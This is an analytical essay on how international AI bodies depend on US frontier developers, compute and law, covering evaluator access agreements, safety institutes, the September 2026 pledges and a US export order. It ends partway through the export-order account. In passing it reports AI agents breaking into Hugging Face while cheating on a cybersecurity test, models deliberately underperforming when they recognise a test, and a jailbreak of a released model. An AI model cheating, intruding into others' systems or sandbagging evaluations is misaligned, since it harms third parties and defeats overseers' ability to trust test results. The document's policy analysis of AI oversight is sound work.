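# How far international AI institutions depend on the leading AI developers and the United States

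## What an international AI body needs and who holds it

An international AI body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which several states work together to study artificial intelligence, test it, set rules for it, monitor its development or develop it. Few exist, and they are new. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 founding members, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a mapping by Maas and Villalobos of 47 proposals for such institutions.

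Most of the ambitious proposals are hard to carry out because an international body would want to examine or restrain things that already belong to others. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the AI models that are at or near the most capable level. Most of these companies are American, and most of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is in the United States. A developer's host jurisdiction is the state whose law governs it because the company, its staff or its computers are there. For most frontier developers, that state is the United States. A body that wants to test a model before its release, or to count the chips in a data centre, therefore needs permission that a company or the US government can refuse.

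How much a refusal to cooperate harms an international AI body depends on the body's purpose. It would harm a panel that reads papers far less than an inspectorate that has to enter buildings.

### The functions proposed since 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) identifies eight tasks that might need doing internationally, then considers what sort of organisation could do them. Four of the tasks concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

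They then sorted the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering; ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation; and the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced systems or buy access to them and pass the benefits on, much as Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, as CERN does in physics, and give them computers and advanced models to work on.

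The paper names the main obstacles for each proposed institution, and two of these are plainly forms of dependence. The AI Safety Project might not get adequate access to AI models, and the Governance Organization might not persuade states to take part. The Commission faces different problems, namely political influence on its science and a thin research literature, and US participation would solve neither.

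A year later the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reduced the functions to four: scientific understanding, standards, sharing of benefits and collective security. It argued that several overlapping institutions would perform them, some open to every state and others to only a few. If that is right, a state may be essential to one institution but not to another.

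Together, these lists give seven functions, counting model evaluation separately because national testing institutes now do it by agreement with developers. The functions need different inputs.

| Function | What the body needs | Who can withhold it | Dependence on the US and its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Published research, experts' time, a modest budget | Almost nobody, for published work; developers, for internal results | Slight |
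| Standards | Technical knowledge, agreement among members, firms that comply | Developers; governments that decline to write the standard into law | Moderate |
| Model evaluation | Access to models, preferably before release; compute for the tests | Developers; the host government, through export control; nobody, once a developer has published the model's parameters | Heavy for closed models |
| Verification | Inspection rights, records of training runs, counts of chips | The host government; owners and tenants of data centres | Heavy |
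| Enforcement | Penalties: fines, closed markets, loss of chips or technology | The host government, for orders at home; each member, for its own market; states that supply chips | Heavy |
| Joint development | Chips, electricity, engineers, very large sums of money | Chip suppliers and the governments that license them; national treasuries | Heavy |
| Sharing of benefits | Models or compute to share; money for training and infrastructure | Developers, cloud companies, donor states | Moderate |

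Scientific assessment depends least on the leading developers and the United States. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues use as a benchmark involved 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. A government that boycotts such an assessment can embarrass it or withhold funding, but the published papers remain available. AI is harder to assess than climate because private corporations develop most of the advanced systems and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, share too little about them. A panel without American cooperation would learn of some results late and know little about unreleased models, but it could still do most of its work.

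Standards fall in the middle. Any group of states can write one, and a good standard sometimes spreads voluntarily. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside FATF adopt its rules because they see an advantage in doing so. A standard for training frontier models is harder to spread this way because only a few developers could apply it, and it has no effect if none of them adopts it.

The body starts to need non-public resources when it evaluates models. The developer holds the model on its own servers and decides what outsiders may do with it. It can have good reasons to restrict access, such as stopping competitors from imitating the model or preventing people from using it in cyberattacks.

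Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. The more suspicious the parties are, the more checking it requires. Ho and colleagues describe a range of approaches. At the mild end, states report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate. FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization go further and monitor whether governments have adopted the right rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. At the far end, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, somewhat as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. The more intrusive a proposal is, the harder it is to get states to agree to it, because they fear that rivals will cheat in secret and that inspectors will take secrets home.

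A group of states could do part of the checking from outside, with satellites and intelligence, because large data centres are hard to hide. But satellites cannot show which model is being trained in a building or whether the developer has run the safety tests it promised. Ho and colleagues expected close inspection of training runs to depend more on arrangements negotiated with the inspected state than on satellites and intelligence. States negotiated such arrangements, with difficulty, for the Chemical Weapons Convention but failed to do so for the Biological Weapons Convention.

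Ho and colleagues propose enforcing an international body's rules partly by offering participating states access to advanced AI and computing resources, and refusing both to states that stay out. That might work on a small country with no AI industry, but it cannot work on the United States, whose companies own most of what the body would be offering. Ho and colleagues also suggest that members could restrict AI imports from countries without certification, as states close their airports to flights from places without ICAO certification. This threat relies on access to the members' own markets, which they do control.

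Through joint development, an international body could build its own frontier model and would not need access to anyone else's, but the obstacle is cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware. It projects that, on existing trends, the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware, two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Ho and colleagues had already suspected that cost would be an obstacle, and their Collaborative might contract for technology from the frontier developers, in which case it would depend on the same companies it was meant to be an alternative to.

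Sharing benefits is easier, because a clinic or a school seldom needs the very best model. Frontier developers have little to withhold when a somewhat older or freely published model is good enough. The hard part is often developing local training, infrastructure, and businesses that can use the technology.

### How a state gets authority over a company

So far, "the host government" has meant whoever can grant or refuse what an international AI body needs. Identifying who that is in a given case requires some legal analysis.

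Suppose a company based in California rents a data centre in Norway and sells its model to customers in Brazil. Norway has authority because of territory. The data centre is there, so inspectors can enter it if Norwegian law allows, and police can enforce a court order. The United States has authority because of nationality. The company exists under American law, so its directors can face American penalties for what it does in Norway. Brazil has authority because of effects. The company's conduct affects the Brazilian market, so Brazil can set conditions for selling there, and fine the company or shut it out if it breaks them.

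A state may write rules about conduct abroad, but it may not send officials to enforce them in another state without that state's permission. Brazil can require the company to share its test results as a condition of staying in the Brazilian market, but it cannot send an inspector to California to collect them. If the company chooses to leave, Brazil loses the product and still doesn't have the results.

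The different links often lead to different governments. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where AI firms have their headquarters from where the work happens. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. American law uses another link, the technology inside a product. Brookings notes that the Commerce Department's foreign direct product rules cover some semiconductor equipment that foreign companies make abroad using American technology.

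An international body has no territory, nationals or market of its own, so it gets its authority from the states that join it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. If every country except the United States signed an AI inspection treaty, the treaty would give inspectors no right to enter a data centre in Texas. A treaty between states also does not usually bind companies directly. Each member state passes a law to carry out what it promised, and that law binds the companies within its jurisdiction.

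A developer could invite them in if American law allowed it. Companies sit in many international AI forums, sometimes next to ministers, but Natorski thinks states still set the agenda, decide the wording of agreements and determine whether anyone carries them out, although most agreements so far are non-binding.

### Where the developers, the chips and the money are

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are often listed as the leading Western developers, and all five are American-owned. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives the United Kingdom a real territorial link to part of frontier development, but its parent company is in California. The broader category of "notable" models includes more countries. In 2025 the United States produced 59, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to a South Korean ministry's figures, reported by Brookings and based on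 a list kept by the research institute Epoch AI. "Notable" is a looser test than "frontier", so these figures probably understate the concentration among the most advanced models.

The US government has authority over most of the world's AI compute, and American companies own it. Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that, as of March 2025, about 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. They also found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

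The newest figures come from a different method. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have gone. In October 2026 it put 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips (summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly numbers. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives 78% for the first half of 2026 and puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. China's share of computing power is lower than its share of chips because it relies on less powerful chips, partly as a result of US export controls.

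The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% does not necessarily mean that China lost ground, because one estimate counts known supercomputers, the other counts chips delivered, and both rely on limited data about China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on verified systems, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The American share is more certain, since two quite different methods put it close to three quarters.

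Investment is the most lopsided input, at least as usually measured. Brookings cites the Stanford AI Index for 2026, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true ratio is certainly smaller, and 23 to one is not a measure of national effort. For a would-be joint project, the absolute sums are more daunting than the ratio. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had $230 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion from them in 2027. Some of that money goes abroad and some has little to do with AI, but an international fund of $10 billion would still equal only about four days of the five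 companies' capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate.

### How much would a body cover?

Coverage is the share of frontier developers or frontier compute that falls under the jurisdiction of a body's members. For compute the sum is simple. Let $s_i$ be the share of the world's AI compute on the territory of state $i$, and let $M$ be the set of member states. Then coverage is

$$C(M) = \sum_{i \in M} s_i.$$

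Epoch puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%. A body that every state joins would cover 100%. Without the United States it would cover 28%, and without either country about 18%. A body missing only China would cover about 90%.

On this measure, an international body loses about seven times as much coverage without the United States as without China, and the loss from a US absence is growing. A body without the United States would have covered 37–40% of newly supplied compute each year from 2022 to 2024, but only 22% in the first half of 2026. The 22% figure is arguably the better guide, because developers tend to train their leading models on recent chips.

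These percentages cover all AI compute, and Epoch AI argues that most of it probably does not go to the top frontier labs. Much of it serves recommendation systems, search and ordinary cloud customers. Poleg, who keeps a public dashboard built on Epoch's model database, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. A body without those two countries would cover 18% of the world's AI compute but almost none of the frontier training that it was presumably set up to watch.

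The 28% includes data centres abroad that are subject to American influence, because the big US cloud companies commonly build in other countries. Counting compute by owner instead of location gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including their machines outside the United States. The remaining 29% includes the holdings of other American firms, so the members of a body without the United States would have authority, based on the owner's nationality, over less than 29%.

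If Ireland, for example, joined an international AI body and the United States did not, a data centre in Ireland would be of some value to that body because Irish law applies to the building. But the owner is an American company that may be under American orders, and if the two governments make opposite demands, it will have to disobey one of them. The company may also move its sensitive work elsewhere, which is much easier with software than with a steel mill.

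Renting also makes it harder to tell who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns the chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. An inspector who has counted every chip in a building still needs the cloud company's records, or the customer's, to know whose model is running. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at its disposal, about 1 million of them through foreign clouds. A count by location would attribute those rented chips, over a fifth of China's estimated supply, to other countries.

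Smuggling may also make China's share larger than recorded. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If customs records place those chips in Malaysia or another third country, China's real share is closer to 13%, and coverage without the United States and China is closer to 15% than 18%.

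The highest figure, 100% when everyone joins, may be the most misleading, because coverage measures only legal reach. A body also needs buy-in, which includes the access, information, money or legal authority that it cannot do its work without. A state can sign a treaty and attend every meeting without providing any of these. Coverage sets an upper limit on buy-in but does not show how close to that limit a body will get.

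### Open-weight and Chinese models a few months behind

This dependence could weaken, mainly because other developers are not far behind the leading ones. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the trained parameters of their models, and anyone with enough compute can run and test these open-weight models without permission. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had half a year earlier.

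Other estimates are close to this one. TIME, citing Epoch, reports that Chinese language models lag American ones by an average of seven months, and the Institute for Progress puts the lag at about six and a half. The three estimates are not fully independent, because two of them come from Epoch and the categories "Chinese" and "open-weight" overlap.

A half-year lag is only a nuisance for a body that assesses science, develops test methods or shares benefits. Such a body can study capabilities six months later on its own machines and publish what it likes. Brookings observes that near-frontier Chinese models cost very little to obtain, which also weakens the case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. But half a year is too late for a body that wants to catch a dangerous capability before release, and published parameters don't show an inspector what a developer is training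 now.

The short lag also limits what American consent can achieve. Suppose the United States joined a body and its developers withheld a dangerous capability. If an open-weight model from elsewhere reached the same level seven months later, the agreement would have delayed the capability's availability by seven months. Judging by shares of compute, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, would therefore overstate how much lasting restraint a body could secure with the United States alone and understate its need for China.

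There is reason to doubt that the lag will stay short. The Institute for Progress credits the United States with roughly a 16-fold advantage in training compute. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If this decline were the only thing helping the followers, they would need $2\log_{10}16 \approx 2.4$ years to overcome a 16-fold disadvantage, but the observed lag is about half a year. The comparison is crude, since no company trains a model on a whole country's chips and the rate of decline is an estimate from 2023, but the difference is still large enough to need explaining.

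The institute attributes this in large part to distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, including other companies' models. Beijing has rejected American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively and maliciously. Better algorithms and a sensible concentration of scarce chips could also be part of the explanation. But to the extent that distillation is the reason, the followers keep up because the leaders sell access to their best models, and the lag could grow if a leader stopped selling, by choice or on a government's orders. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their parameters, for commercial reasons or on instructions from Beijing, so an international body that relied on their open-weight models would depend on Beijing's permission instead of Washington's.

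## How outside evaluators get access to models

Before a closed model is released, outsiders can use it only with the developer's consent. Private evaluators and a few government institutes already test closed models with such consent. An international body with no authority over the developer would also have to negotiate for access, so their arrangements are the best guide to what it would get.

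### The agreement

An outside evaluation begins with a contract between the evaluator and the developer, and there is no standard form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who show outsiders non-public information usually write a separate contract for each case, on terms the public rarely sees. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models by agreement with developers. They know the business first-hand but would also gain if it grew.

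OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement that also covers the contract's terms. OpenAI offers to pay all evaluators, in money or free use of its models, whatever the results, though some decline payment.

A developer can refuse any testing at this stage. It can also limit the test to a narrower question than the evaluator wanted, or choose a different evaluator, and the public would probably never hear of either.

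### What the tester gets to see

The lowest level of access is the ordinary customer interface. It shows what the public will be able to do with the model, but it's a poor guide to what the model is capable of. If the model refuses to help a tester with a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but be trained to refuse. The difference matters a great deal if somebody later finds a way round the refusals.

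Testers ask for a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed. For GPT-5, OpenAI let organisations working on cybersecurity and biology test the model both with and without its protections. It also gave several evaluators the model's reasoning traces, the text that a model writes to itself while working towards an answer. A model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose, and sometimes only the trace shows this. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

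All of this concerns a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release comes too late, because a company uses its models internally long before it sells them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Catching it would have required access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training records and the staff who monitor the agents.

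The fullest level of access is a copy of the weights, the model's trained parameters. A tester with a copy could run any experiment at any time without the developer watching. The tester could also leak the entire model, so developers have the most reason to refuse this level of access.

| Access | What the tester can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What customers will be able to do | Abilities behind the model's refusals |
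| Safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Deliberate underperformance |
| Reasoning traces | Signs that the model recognises a test or is concealing something | How training produced the behaviour |
| Checkpoints, training records, documents and staff | When a problem arose and how the company responded | Anything outside the agreed scope |
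| Weights | Nearly anything about that one model | The company's other models, its decisions and its incidents |

The last row shows why weights alone wouldn't satisfy an inspector. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and its decisions, and they grade audits on four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

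### Running the tests and publishing the results

Better access doesn't guarantee a valid result. According to OpenAI, a test can mislead if the model finds a shortcut to a high score or refuses the task, if its training data included the questions, or if a problem is impossible to solve as written. Evaluators can check for some of these alone, but it helps to search the training data for the test questions, and only the developer has that data.

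Some tests also need more computing power and engineering than evaluators have. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to review the method and the evidence. This was a sensible division of labour, but it meant that the company under examination produced the data.

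The developer reads an evaluator's findings before anyone else does. Under the excerpts that OpenAI published, the evaluator needs the company's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews such work for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published after this kind of review. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. They also make everything a tester produces with a non-public model confidential, and they count each version of a model separately. So if OpenAI releases a model with its safeguards on, findings about the version without safeguards can remain secret.

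### What follows from a bad result

Under a voluntary agreement, the evaluator reports its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss recommended changes to the experiment, and OpenAI adopted some of them and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. METR's criticism of part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February 2026 led to a second round, in which METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match. These reviews affected documents and methods, but neither the gpt-oss reviewers nor METR could have delayed a release.

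Governments with jurisdiction over a developer can do more than an international body can. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An international body that had found the same incidents could at most have published them, and only if its contract allowed it.

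### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States, the two governments that test the most frontier models, also get access by agreement with developers. Both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up three months later. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that none of the three had regulatory powers. The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030. The American institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million.

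British funding paid for expertise, which helps persuade developers to cooperate, but it gave UK AISI no right to access their models. Leading developers pledged in 2023 to let the institute test their models. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, while OpenAI had shared models that were already on sale and it was unclear whether it had shared any before release. OpenAI submitted its o1 model to the British and American institutes before launching it in December 2024, more than a year after the pledge. UK AISI had no way to hurry the company in the meantime.

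The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but UK AISI still has no statutory power to demand access to them. With such a power, British officials could enforce an order against Google DeepMind's people and offices in London, but their main sanction against OpenAI or Anthropic would be the loss of British business. A law would still be useful in both cases, because a company could no longer decline quietly and would have to comply, break the law or give up British sales.

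The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and officials from other parts of the government can take part, in classified settings if necessary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. These included some of unreleased advanced models, though NIST doesn't say how many.

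In 2024, the institute whose government had jurisdiction over most of the developers had the smaller staff and budget. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, but a company has more reason to please the government that licenses its exports and buys its products than to please a foreign one. The arrangement also serves American purposes, since CAISI tests for national security risks and helps the government follow international competition in AI. Work done in a classified setting is hard to share with colleagues abroad.

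### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is the closest thing to an international testing body, but most of its members started with few resources for testing. Canada had set aside C$50 million for its institute. France contributed an evaluation centre, but Araujo and colleagues could not determine its funding.

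For its first joint test, the network used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that the American, British and Singaporean institutes could run without needing Meta's permission. The test was useful for comparing methods, since two laboratories can get different scores from the same model. It did not show that the network could test a closed model before release. The British and American institutes did test o1 before its release, but OpenAI had chosen to work with those two institutes, not with the network.

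Joining the network doesn't entitle an institute to test unreleased models, because the developers aren't parties to it. A member that has access can't simply share what it learns, either. Under OpenAI's published terms for private evaluators, sharing a tester's results from an unreleased model would breach the contract. Agreements with governments may be looser, but a developer worried about leaks will worry more as more institutes receive the results. Kenya's officials can therefore learn testing methods from their British colleagues and test any public model, but this doesn't bring them closer to getting access to unreleased ones.

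A network could in principle negotiate one agreement that covered every member. Developers would avoid nine further negotiations, but they would have to trust the least secure member with whatever they gave the most trusted one. They would therefore probably offer the group less than they now give UK AISI.

### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, the leading developers promised outside evaluators far more access than pre-release testing. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI and pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a legally non-binding accord at the White House, committing to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

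Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

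The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

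Few evaluators get terms as good as METR's. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR may owe its terms partly to the publicity.

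OpenAI did not name its evaluators until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people in the company for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests of model behaviour, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work.

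Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what it can learn and publish. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, but can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo considers this right to describe its own limits essential, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

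Critics compared the programme with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House accord and is glad it exists, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms, because evaluators who need permission to speak to employees do not have the access an ordinary employee has.

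In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and if that's true, evaluators who have the right to interview them will learn less from doing so.

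### Can an evaluator afford to be harsh?

METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all need the developers to give them access again next year. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might lose its access, so it has a reason to soften its findings or choose questions that are unlikely to produce harsh ones, and it may do so without noticing. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. They also want ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being examined. Money is only part of the problem, since METR accepts no payment for its work and still depends on developers for access and for free use of their models.

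A common argument for voluntary access is that companies disclose more through goodwill than under compulsion. On this view, a company under a legal duty hands over what the law lists and disputes the rest, while one that trusts its evaluator can also share things legislators would not have thought to request.

METR's work at Anthropic supports the reply quite well. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided interviews with staff, test scores for unreleased models and a private version of its August risk report. This work began before the September pledge and is separate from the embedded team, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A law would probably not have produced the same access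 in the same period.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set to give early warning of risk from automated research. METR published this weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, which suggests that being invited back was not METR's main concern.

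METR's candour doesn't prove that the incentive is harmless, because METR is unusually well placed. Donors pay its staff, and its reputation makes it hard for developers to exclude. A small firm that depended on one developer's fees would find it much harder to publish the same report. There is also no way to count the findings that evaluators softened in draft.

Redaction is the bigger weakness in METR's case. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He may well be right, but readers still have to take METR's word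 for conclusions that rest on material they can't see.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor foundation for safety standards. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In fields with settled methods, such as financial accounting, an auditor's signature can stand in for the evidence because other accountants would have applied the same rules. Evaluators of frontier models are still working out the rules, so other researchers need to see the evidence to argue with them. The problem is worse for an international body, whose member governments would have to rely on the opaque judgment of evaluators selected by a foreign company.

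OpenAI's programme weakens the case for voluntary access. The access Altman promised in September had shrunk by November, and no one could hold the company to the original promise. A legal right to interview staff would not have shrunk in those two months. Voluntary access also misses companies that prefer not to take part. xAI, for example, signed with CAISI in May but was not among the four companies in METR's pilot. The companies made their boldest offers after a scandal, while politicians were watching, so some of their apparent goodwill is probably fear of regulation.

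Access can therefore rest on both law and agreement. A law can set a minimum for every developer in its reach, as the European Union's power to demand information does, and a willing company can still go beyond it. The deepest access so far has come from agreement, but developers gave it to evaluators they already knew, most of all METR, which had worked with them for years. An international body would have no such history. Its staff would also include foreign nationals, and American export law can treat showing them controlled technology as an export, so the developer's consent might not be enough.

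## What United States law can forbid and what it would have to permit

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two AI models that many of them were already using. It used export control law, which lets a government forbid transfers of goods, software or technology to foreigners, or require a license for them. A legal note in the National Law Review called this the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but they are the best evidence so far of how the US government can block an outside evaluator's access to a developer's models.

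### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a much smaller group. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped the company look for ways round Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

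A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to US officials. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

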